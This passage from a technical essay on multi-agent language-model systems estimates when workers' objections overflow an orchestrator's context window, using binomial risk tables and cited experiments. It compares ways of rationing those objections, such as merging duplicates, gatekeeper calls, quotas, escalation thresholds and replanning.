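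The study's averages give little support for this. Agents sent 0.39 messages per turn in the centralized structure, 0.41 in the decentralized one and only 0.24 in the hybrid. The curve predicts 33% success for the hybrid, but it reached 45%. Multiplying messages per turn by turns per task gives 10.6 to 10.8 messages per task for all three structures, so we can't tell from their similar success rates what happens when an orchestrator receives more messages.

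#### Adding agents

The number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues estimate that n agents take 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 turns, or about 69 for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that with more than three or four agents, each has too little capacity for reasoning.

This conclusion depends on a fixed budget. The experiments allowed about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per task, which is 667 per turn for a single agent and 173 in the centralized structure. At 157 turns, each turn would get only 31 tokens, about the length of a sentence. An operator willing to pay for more tokens could avoid that limit. The formula also comes from teams of at most four agents, so its figure for ten is an extrapolation.

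In a direct test with one, three, five, seven and nine agents, the limit was somewhat higher. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with nine. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the centralized structure improved little beyond five agents.

This is the closest these experiments come to testing an overloaded parent, but it can't separate overload from other causes. A larger team may do worse because the orchestrator can't handle all the reports, because the task doesn't divide into nine useful parts, or because the workers duplicate one another's work. The workers were also reporting findings rather than objections that required the orchestrator to change its plan.

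### Whether the orchestrator or the workers matter more

If the parent is the bottleneck, a better parent model should help more than better worker models. Kim and colleagues tested this on the web-browsing benchmark by combining a strong and a weak model from the same company. The figures are success rates in the centralized structure.

| Strong and weak model | Strong model in every role | Weak orchestrator, strong workers | Strong orchestrator, weak workers |
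|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano | 34% | 21% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 43% | 42% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 37% | 23% | 18% |

Weak workers did more harm than a weak orchestrator in all three cases, so Kim and colleagues suggest that the workers' ability matters more. But the differences are only 2 to 5 points on a benchmark of 100 tasks, well within what chance could produce. A weak orchestrator also lowered the GPT-5 team's score by 13 points and the Gemini team's by 14. The Claude row is doubtful because elsewhere the study reports 32% for the team with the strong model in every role, which would make the weak orchestrator an improvement.

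Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*. They examined failures in four systems that do research, write programs, browse the web and search documents. They attributed 32.4% of the failures to the workers and most of the rest to the orchestrator.

A separate experiment kept seven workers based on GPT-4 and GPT-4o and tried about two dozen models as the orchestrator. The share of tasks completed depended heavily on the orchestrator, ranging from 7% with DeepSeek-R1 to 44% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the tasks were artificial. A program worked backwards from each answer to construct the tool outputs that would lead to it, so an orchestrator that tried a reasonable but unexpected route may have found nothing. This might partly explain why GPT-5 completed only 12% of the tasks while the older GPT-4.1 completed 30%.

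In POrchestra's results, the choice of orchestrator also had a large effect. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the worker, the success rate on GAIA2 was 29.7% with an untrained Qwen3.5-9B as orchestrator and 55.5% with Gemini-3-Flash. With Gemini-3-Flash as orchestrator, success ranged only from 47.7% to 55.5% across three worker models. The three workers were probably closer in ability than the two orchestrators were, which would exaggerate the orchestrator's importance relative to the worker's.

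#### How both findings could be true

Zhu and colleagues count whose mistake ended each task, while Kim and colleagues measure what happens when a better model takes over a role. Improving the workers can prevent more failures even when the orchestrator causes most of them. Suppose 60 tasks in 100 fail, 40 because of the orchestrator and 20 because of the workers. If a better orchestrator would avoid a tenth of its failures and better workers would avoid half of theirs, the first change saves four tasks and the second saves ten.

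It is also hard to tell which model caused a failure. If an orchestrator writes an ambiguous subtask and a worker misreads it, researchers may disagree about whether to blame the orchestrator's wording or the worker's failure to ask. A more capable worker might notice the ambiguity and object, as in the crime-rate example, and so prevent the failure despite the bad assignment.

The workers' answers also affect the orchestrator's decisions. Zhu and colleagues measured how unsure the orchestrator was about which worker to call next. This uncertainty fluctuated much less when they replaced the workers' intermediate answers with correct ones, and far more when they inserted faulty ones. Some of the orchestrator's mistakes may therefore begin with a worker's faulty answer.

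Finally, the orchestrators had different jobs. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the orchestrator managed three general workers for at most five rounds. In the other experiment, it chose among seven specialists for up to 20 steps, with each answer added to its record. The second job gives a weak orchestrator more chances to make mistakes.

An orchestrator can handle each exception properly and still lose track of the plan as a whole. GPT-5 scored 92.7 out of 100 for detecting and recovering from workers' errors, and Kimi-K2 scored 95.2, but they completed only 12% and 10% of the tasks.

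### Long records and long reasoning

Every report and objection makes the orchestrator's record longer. To study the effect, Zhu and colleagues calculate the entropy of its choice among workers, which is zero when it is certain whom to call and about 2.8 bits when all seven are equally likely. They model the entropy after t steps as

H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

The first term represents the orchestrator's early exploration of the task, which oscillates and then fades at the rate γ. The second term grows as the record accumulates, and β measures how sensitive the model is to that accumulation. The estimate of β was 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.37 for DeepSeek-V3.1. By the sixth step, the second term therefore adds 1.7 bits of uncertainty for Claude and 2.7 bits for DeepSeek.

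The formula's good fit to the data is weak evidence for the theory behind it. The formula has six adjustable numbers, and the researchers fitted it to the first six steps, so it could match almost any sequence of six averages. The second term also depends on the number of steps, not the length of the record, so it may only reflect later steps being harder.

Inserting faulty answers raised A from 3.16 to 9.85 but lowered β from 0.47 to 0.32. If these values are taken at face value, exceptions made the orchestrator much less certain early on but didn't make it more sensitive to the growing record. The orchestrator called one worker at a time, so this experiment didn't test simultaneous objections either.

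An orchestrator's own reasoning also takes up space in its context. When Zhu and colleagues switched GPT-5 from high to low reasoning effort, it used about 69% fewer tokens, and the share of steps it got right rose from 25.1% to 30.2%. Turning off reasoning in Qwen3-Max also improved its score, to 41.3%. The researchers think that long reasoning draws the model's attention away from its instructions and the workers' reports. Reasoning did help models that knew the costs in the experiments on when to escalate, but those models had only one short case to read, rather than a long record.

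*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, a 2025 paper by Yufeng Du and colleagues, reports that a model can find the right passage in a long text and still reason less well than it would with a short one. Feng and colleagues cite it as a reason for giving each worker its own context. If the result also applies to a parent call, every extra objection could make the parent's decisions slightly worse, even when the context window has room to spare and the parent can repeat each objection correctly.

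## Whether objections would overload a parent call, and how to ration them

None of these experiments sent an orchestrator many objections at once, so for now we can only estimate the risk of overload from the size of the parent's context window, the number of its children and how often they object.

### A parent with twenty children

Suppose a parent call can use 32,000 tokens. The question and the plan take up 6,000, and the parent reserves 16,000 for twenty answers of 800 tokens each. That leaves 10,000 for objections. Each objection uses 1,000 tokens for the child's message and its evidence and 500 for the parent's ruling, or 1,500 in total, so there is room for six. A child that objects still has to answer after the ruling, so the parent must keep the space reserved for that answer.

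If each child objects independently with probability p, the number of objections follows a binomial distribution. The chance that exactly k of the twenty children object is C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k children from twenty. Summing this from k = 7 to k = 20 gives the chance that the window overflows. The last column applies the same risk to a tree with 21 parents, where the first call has twenty children and each of those has twenty of its own.

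| Chance that a child objects | Average number of objections | One parent overflows | At least one of 21 parents overflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 20% | 4 | 9% | 85% |
| 30% | 6 | 39% | Over 99% |

At a 20% objection rate, the average parent uses only four of its six places for objections, but most runs still have an overflow somewhere in the tree. An overflow puts the whole result at risk if it happens at the top, but only one of the first call's twenty answers if it happens at the lower level.

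The first call also receives what the lower parents cannot settle. At a 20% objection rate, the twenty lower parents receive 80 objections between them. If they pass on one in ten, an average of eight reach the first call, more than its window can hold. The s × r condition from the calculation for hierarchies applies here. With twenty children per parent, each level must settle at least 95% of its cases to keep the load from growing.

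The result is sensitive to the length of an objection. If each one is 3,000 tokens long, the window has room for only three, and the risk at a 10% objection rate rises from 0.2% to 13%. Feng and colleagues found that requests worked best with tool outputs attached, so short objections would save space but leave out evidence the parent needs.

If the parent's window fills up, a program can keep the run going by shortening what the parent holds. In the example, nine objections would fit if the program cut each answer from 800 tokens to 625. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) simulates this kind of shortening. Its planner assigns subtasks to agents and sets how much of each result to pass on. When an agent's memory exceeds its limit, the simulator compresses the contents and lowers the quality score, with a larger drop for results that depend on exact details. Ren and colleagues conclude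 that keeping the critical information matters more than adding agents.

The simulated scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the quality of real runs, but the sample was only six models. Leaving out one model at a time gave correlations from 0.42 to 0.95. The simulation therefore supports the general idea that overflow causes a loss of detail better than it supports any particular figure.

### What a larger window changes

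With 52,000 tokens, the parent in the example could hold an objection from every child. But an operator may use a larger window to give the parent more children, and each child's answer also takes up space.

| Window | Children | Room for objections | Overflow at 10% | Overflow at 20% | Overflow at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 20 | 6 | 0.2% | 9% | 39% |
| 64,000 | 20 | All 20 | None | None | None |
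| 64,000 | 40 | 17 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 3% |
| 64,000 | 60 | 6 | 39% | 97% | Over 99% |

Doubling both the window and the number of children reduces the risk, because the plan still takes only 6,000 tokens. Tripling the number of children instead raises the risk well above its original level. A larger window therefore prevents overflow only if the operator leaves some of it empty.

The parent may also make worse decisions long before its window is full, as the context-length results in the previous section suggest. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) calls this a soft cost, separate from the hard limit of the window. It argues that a bigger window only delays reaching the hard limit when the model must reread its whole history at every turn.

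The most direct test is *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* (Patel, 2026), which compared two ways for an orchestrator to answer questions from several agents. In one, the orchestrator's context held the full task and history of every agent. In the other, it held the full record of the agent asking the question and a short status line for each of the others. The model could read 204,800 tokens, enough for the parent in our example to hold 121 objections.

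| Agents | Who wrote the questions | Right answers, shared context | Right answers, separate contexts | Tokens in the shared context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Script | 60.0% | 96.7% | 1,191 |
| 5 | Script | 38.7% | 96.7% | 1,720 |
| 10 | Script | 21.0% | 90.0% | 2,883 |
| 3 | Language models | 62.6% | 79.8% | 1,361 |
| 5 | Language models | 63.3% | 83.7% | 2,275 |

With ten scripted agents, accuracy in the shared context fell to 21% although the text filled less than 2% of the window, so length alone probably does not explain such a large fall. Patel attributes it to contamination, in which material about one agent gets into the answer to another. But only 29% of the replies contained another agent's keywords, so at least half contained neither the right keywords nor another agent's. The layout of the shared prompt may have made it unclear which question the orchestrator had to answer.

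The rows with real agents are more relevant to a tree of calls, and they show smaller effects. A separate context still helped by 17 to 20 points, and the gap was nearly the same with a second judging model. But accuracy in the shared context did not fall as the number of agents rose from three to five. These trials used a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten runs for each figure. They support keeping unrelated material out of a ruling, but they don't show how fast a parent gets worse as objections accumulate.

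### How a parent call differs from a manager

The manager in the earlier examples could settle 16 cases every day, but a parent call has a fixed context window for the whole task. Six objections fill that window whether they arrive together or hours apart, so the queueing formula doesn't apply to it. A program can free some space by deleting settled objections, but the parent then can't consult them when it makes its next ruling or combines the answers.

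If the task has a deadline, a parent call could still run out of time with half its context window empty. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a main agent that planned for its sub-agents to take up to two hours on a task limited to 40 minutes in total. The deadline arrived before it had collected their work. Some main agents in the study also launched so many sub-agents, or gave them so much to investigate, that too little of the budget remained for the critical work.

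#### Copies of the parent

An operator can copy a parent call, which no firm can do with a manager. Twenty copies could each rule on one objection at the same time, with plenty of space in every context window, but their rulings may conflict.

Suppose two children in the bus example need to know whether the town would still have forty buses or need more, and each asks a different copy. If each copy independently chooses forty with probability 80%, their rulings differ in 32% of cases. One child then prices forty buses while the other calculates the savings for fifty, and both return answers that look complete.

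Conflicts between coding agents can stay hidden while the agents work in isolated copies of a program. According to *Context as a Resource* (2026), such agents can pass their own tests and then fail when someone merges their overlapping changes. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* attributes 75 of the problems identified (9.3%) to agents in separate contexts lacking the information to connect their work.

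*HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) restores part of the wider view. It runs one orchestrator for each subtask and gives it the original task, descriptions of the relevant subtasks above it and summaries of the results it depends on. In the bus example, both copies would then know that the town has forty buses now, but neither would know what the other had just decided. To keep their rulings consistent, they would need a shared list of them, and each copy would have to wait for the previous one to finish before reading it. This waiting would use up some of the time that copying saved.

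#### Objections with the same cause

The binomial calculation assumes that children object independently. They often won't, because their subtasks come from the same plan and they may run on the same model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share weaknesses and fail on the same inputs. Twenty such children might all object to an awkward but workable subtask, or all miss the same mistake.

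Suppose 5% of plans are so bad that each child objects with probability 80%, while each child objects to any other plan with probability 10%. The average objection rate is 13.5%. If children objected independently at that rate, a parent would overflow 1.3% of the time. Because objections cluster on the bad plans, a parent overflows 5.2% of the time, and at least one of the 21 parents overflows in about two-thirds of runs.

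Repeated objections can overload a parent call that reads every message, but a program that can merge them handles them much more easily. If sixteen child calls all report that the question doesn't name the depot, there is one problem, and one ruling can settle it.

#### A parent with no memory

A manager who has answered the same question three times will probably write a rule. But a new parent call starts with only the text it receives, so it may split the next town's question in the same faulty way and receive the same objection. The operator has to store the lesson outside the call.

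*RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to do this with teams of coding agents. When a problem recurred, the agents proposed a rule for later work, such as requiring a review before anyone changes a shared interface. The researchers then gave the rules to new agents with no memory of the original problem and measured how much of the new agents' software behaved correctly.

| What the new agents received | Correct behaviour |
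|---|---|
| No rules | 25.4% |
| Rules as text | 34.6% |
| Rules as text, enforced by code | 41.2% |

Stating the rules in text produced more than half of the gain, and enforcing them produced the rest. In the bus example, the text might tell every parent to name the depot in any question about charging, and a program might block any such subtask that didn't. In the main study, teams that made and applied their own rules used about 70% more tokens than similar teams that didn't. The experiment tested rules for shared code, so applying its results to objections to subtasks is an inference.

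Repeated objections can also do harm if the parent's plan was right. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) repeatedly challenged models' answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on mathematics questions fell from about 80% to between 50% and 73%, depending on the wording of the challenge. GPT-4o lost only 3 to 5 points on a different test. A third model's accuracy changed by less than 3 points when it was asked the questions repeatedly without being challenged, so most of the decline came from the pressure. Newer models may resist better. Still, a parent that receives ten needless objections could abandon a good plan, so an operator should ask for evidence with each objection instead of treating the number of objections as proof that the plan is wrong.

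### Ways to ration objections

The table applies six ways of rationing to a parent in our example that faces four objections, the average at a 20% objection rate. We assume that the parent keeps a 100-token note of any ruling made elsewhere.

| Method | Space used in the parent's window | Tokens used elsewhere | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationing | 6,000 | None | None with many objections at once |
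| Merge duplicates (two of the four match) | 4,500 | 7,000 | Inference |
| Gatekeeper call that settles three of the four | 1,800 | 11,500 | Inference from published designs |
| Quota of six | 6,000, and never above 9,000 | None | In use, but nobody has compared quotas of different sizes |
| Threshold set to an escalation budget | Depends on the budget | Little | Tested for handing over whole tasks |
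| Fresh call for each objection | 400 | 30,000 | Tested with up to five real agents |
| Replan above a set count | Room for a new plan | The children's discarded work | Inference |

#### Merging and screening

A separate call can read the four messages, merge the two that raise the same problem, and send three to the parent. Merging them before the parent rules also prevents contradictory answers to the same question. In *JevBench* (2026), a test of models that choose among preset answers, one model read all the questions in a request as a single sequence. It gave a repeated question the same answer in only 67% of tests, because it had already read the first copy when it reached the second. Nineteen models that processed each question separately gave matching answers in every such test.

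The merging call can mistakenly combine questions that need separate answers. "Which depot?" and "Does either depot have room for chargers?" both concern depots, but an answer to the first doesn't settle the second. A child whose objection is wrongly merged with another's may carry on with a bad subtask. The merged message should therefore list the children it covers and let each of them reply that the ruling doesn't answer its question.

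A gatekeeper call goes further and settles objections itself. It needs the question and the plan but not the twenty answers, so a 32,000-token window has room for 17 objections instead of six. *Context as a Resource* describes a working design like this, in which a permanent router filters incoming events and writes summaries for the workers. Screening is most useful when a few child calls produce most of the noise. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes a compliance system in which one detector agent filled the shared context with dozens of false alarms.

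Like human gatekeepers, the call can settle a case it should have passed on. If it settles three objections per parent and gets one in ten wrong, it will make about six wrong rulings per run across 21 parents. An operator could have the parent check a random sample, at 1,500 tokens per case, to find out whether the real error rate is higher.

#### Quotas

With a quota of six, a program admits up to six objections and tells any other objecting children to follow their default rule, so the parent's window can't overflow. The quota blocks fewer objections than the overflow figures suggest. At a 20% objection rate, 9% of parents have more than six objecting children, but the quota blocks only about 3% of all objections. At a 30% rate, it blocks 13%. Under a bad plan with an 80% rate, it blocks about ten of the sixteen objections, though most of those ten are duplicates.

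The harm from limiting objections depends on which ones the limit blocks. First come, first served favours child calls that fail quickly, but problems that take longer to discover may be more serious. It might be better to rank objections by how many other subtasks they affect, since only the parent can settle objections that affect several. This suggestion is an inference, and it may be hard to apply because a child that sees only its own subtask may not know what else its objection affects.

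A quota for each child doesn't cap the total number of requests the parent receives. In the trials with real agents, Patel allowed each agent at most three requests per task, but twenty children with that limit could still send sixty. Patel also lets agents mark how urgent a request is. An urgent request can interrupt the orchestrator, a medium one waits while the agent continues on a default path, and the orchestrator handles the least urgent ones in batches. The experiments didn't measure the effect of these urgency levels.

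Instead of a fixed allowance, an operator can give more help to a child that stays stuck. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCollab*, do this with a small model that works by default and a large one that takes over when the small one reports no progress. The large model may then run for at most

B = min(Bmax, B₀ + k × l)

steps, where l is the number of failed progress checks in a row, B₀ is the basic allowance, k is the increase per failure and Bmax is the cap. With B₀ = 2 and k = 2, the large model gets four steps after the first failure and six after the second, unless the cap is lower.

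On 289 web-research questions in Chinese, the growing allowance gave 33.9% correct answers and a fixed one gave 32.5%, a difference of four questions that could easily be chance. The small model alone scored 18.3% and the large one 34.6%, so nearly all of the benefit came from handing work to the large model, whichever allowance was used. The small model also reported its progress wrongly in about 3% of checks in one system and 7% in another. It corrected most of these errors at the next step, but only because it checked its progress at every step. A child that decides just once whether to object could not correct its errors this way.

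Allowances that grow with each objection fit less well in a shared context window. Suppose a child's first ruling takes 500 tokens, its second 1,000 and its third 1,500. If each objection takes another 1,000 tokens, three objections and their rulings use 6,000 of the 10,000 tokens available. The cap then matters more than how fast the allowance grows.

#### A threshold set to an escalation budget

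A quota acts after children have objected. A threshold acts earlier, by setting how uncertain a child must be before it objects. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, choose the threshold so that a planned share of tasks goes to a stronger model. The weak model can hand a task over when it first reads it or at any later step, so the budget has to cover both. If p_esc is the total share to hand over and p_q the share handed over at the start, the share of the remaining tasks to hand over later is

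p_a = (p_esc − p_q)/(1 − p_q)

If the target is 20% and 10% of tasks are referred at the start, the second threshold has to refer 0.10/0.90 = 11.1%, because it applies only to the tasks that are left. Out of 100 tasks, ten go up immediately, and 11.1% of the other 90 makes ten more.

To find the thresholds, Wang and colleagues first ran each weak model alone on a set of reference tasks. They recorded its hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text and images. A new state counts as uncertain if it is closer to states from past failures than to states from past successes. In our example, the first threshold would be the score that 10% of the reference tasks exceed at the start.

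The second threshold uses each remaining task's highest score at any step, because one high score triggers a handover. If a programmer instead chose a score that 11.1% of single steps exceed, a child with twenty independent steps would have about a 90% chance of exceeding it at least once. Real steps resemble one another, so the chance would be lower, but still far above the budget.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with four weak models on 262 computer-use tasks, with Claude Opus 5 as the strong model. Its success rate was 7 to 12 percentage points higher than that of random handovers at the same rate. With one of the weak models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it matched the success rate of using Opus 5 for everything and cost 19% less.

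The budget was harder to keep. All four models had a target of 25% at the start and 50% overall, but the actual shares ranged from 43% to 64%. Wang and colleagues explain that refitting the score changes its scale slightly and that new tasks can differ from the reference tasks. The starting threshold may not have been worthwhile either. In one comparison without later oversight, the success rate was 71.7% with handovers only during the work and 67.9% when the starting threshold was added. Shaikh likewise found that a model's confidence before it begins is a poor predictor of whether its answer will be right.

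Even if objections stay within budget on average, chance will overload some parents. At a rate of exactly 20%, one parent in eleven or twelve receives more than six objections. If the real rate exceeded the target by as much as in the worst of the four tests, it would be 25.6%, and 23% of parents would receive more than six. To keep the risk to 1% per parent, the target would have to be about 13%. If 10% of children were referred at the start, only 3.3% of the rest could object later. A quota is therefore still useful as a backstop.

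Applying the method to objections also changes its purpose. In the experiment, the strong model took over the task and kept it to the end, whereas a parent is supposed to correct the subtask and give it back. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures the weak model's risk of failure, which may be high on tasks where the strong model would fail too. Similarly, a child can be very uncertain about a subtask that the parent described well. Rationing by this score would use part of the budget on that child, although no ruling would help it.

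#### A fresh call for every objection

A fresh call for each objection reads the 6,000 tokens of question and plan and the child's 1,000-token message, but nothing about the other objections. With a 500-token ruling, each call uses 7,500 tokens. Handling four objections this way uses 30,000 tokens, compared with 6,000 in the parent's own window.

Patel's results allow a rough estimate of how many errors the extra tokens would prevent. At a 20% objection rate, the 21 parents receive 84 objections. If the accuracy Patel found with five real agents also held here, a shared context would produce about 31 wrong rulings and separate contexts about 14. Separate contexts would use about 500,000 more tokens to avoid 17 errors, or about 30,000 tokens per error. That is probably worthwhile near the top of the tree, where a wrong ruling can waste the work of hundreds of calls, but not for a minor question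 at the bottom. This estimate counts each token once, so it overstates the difference in token use if the parent rereads its whole window for every ruling.

*Judged in Company* (2026) gives another reason to judge cases separately. It asked models to judge several ambiguous items in one prompt, then regrouped the items at random. The regrouping changed about one decision in seven for small models and one in ten for larger ones. Both the neighbouring items and the model's own earlier verdicts affected its decisions. Taking a majority vote over nine orderings of the batch left more than half of the changes in place. If objections behave like these items, a parent's decision on one child's objection depends partly on which other objections are in the same prompt.

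*Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) also gives some support for batching, arguing that it curbs needless reasoning. But the paper's batches contained similar, independent questions, whereas twenty objections to different parts of a plan are neither similar nor independent. The paper warns that very mixed batches may become less coherent.

Related objections are harder to handle in fresh calls, because each ruling may depend on the others. Patel designed one scenario to favour the shared context, in which five agents built successive parts of a recommendation system. Separate contexts still did better, by 94.0% to 56.7%. However, the agents' questions were scripted and each had a known right answer, so the test couldn't detect two reasonable rulings that contradict each other. Until someone tests that, it is safer to merge related objections and give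 each group its own call.

#### Replanning above a set count

When enough children object, the parent should stop ruling on their objections and write a new plan. The replanning rule for schedules is based on the assumption that a plan gets worse as it ages, but a parent's plan is more often bad from the start, so early objections are useful mainly as evidence about the plan.

Suppose, as before, that 5% of plans are bad, and that each child objects with probability 80% under a bad plan and 10% under a good one. The parent sends out five of its twenty subtasks first. By Bayes' rule, each objection multiplies the odds that the plan is bad by 8, and each answer without an objection multiplies them by 0.22.

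| Objections from the first five children | Chance that the plan is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 98% |

If a parent call sent out five of its twenty children first and replanned after three objections, it would catch 94% of the bad plans and discard fewer than 1% of the good ones. It would also spare the other fifteen children from working on a plan that had to change. But every task would take longer, because those fifteen have to wait for the first five. On a quick task whose children use little compute, it may be better to send out all twenty at once and accept the wasted work.

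These figures depend on the invented rates, which an operator would need to replace with rates from records of past runs. They also assume that the first five subtasks are typical of the rest and that the children object independently once the plan is fixed. If the children share a model that objects too readily to a certain phrase, five objections give little more evidence than one. Trying one of the five subtasks with a different model would help detect this.

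The call that writes the new plan should receive the merged objections, because the same model given the same question may otherwise repeat its mistake. If the second plan also draws three objections from its first five children, the problem is probably in the question the parent received. The parent should then send its own objection to the call above it.
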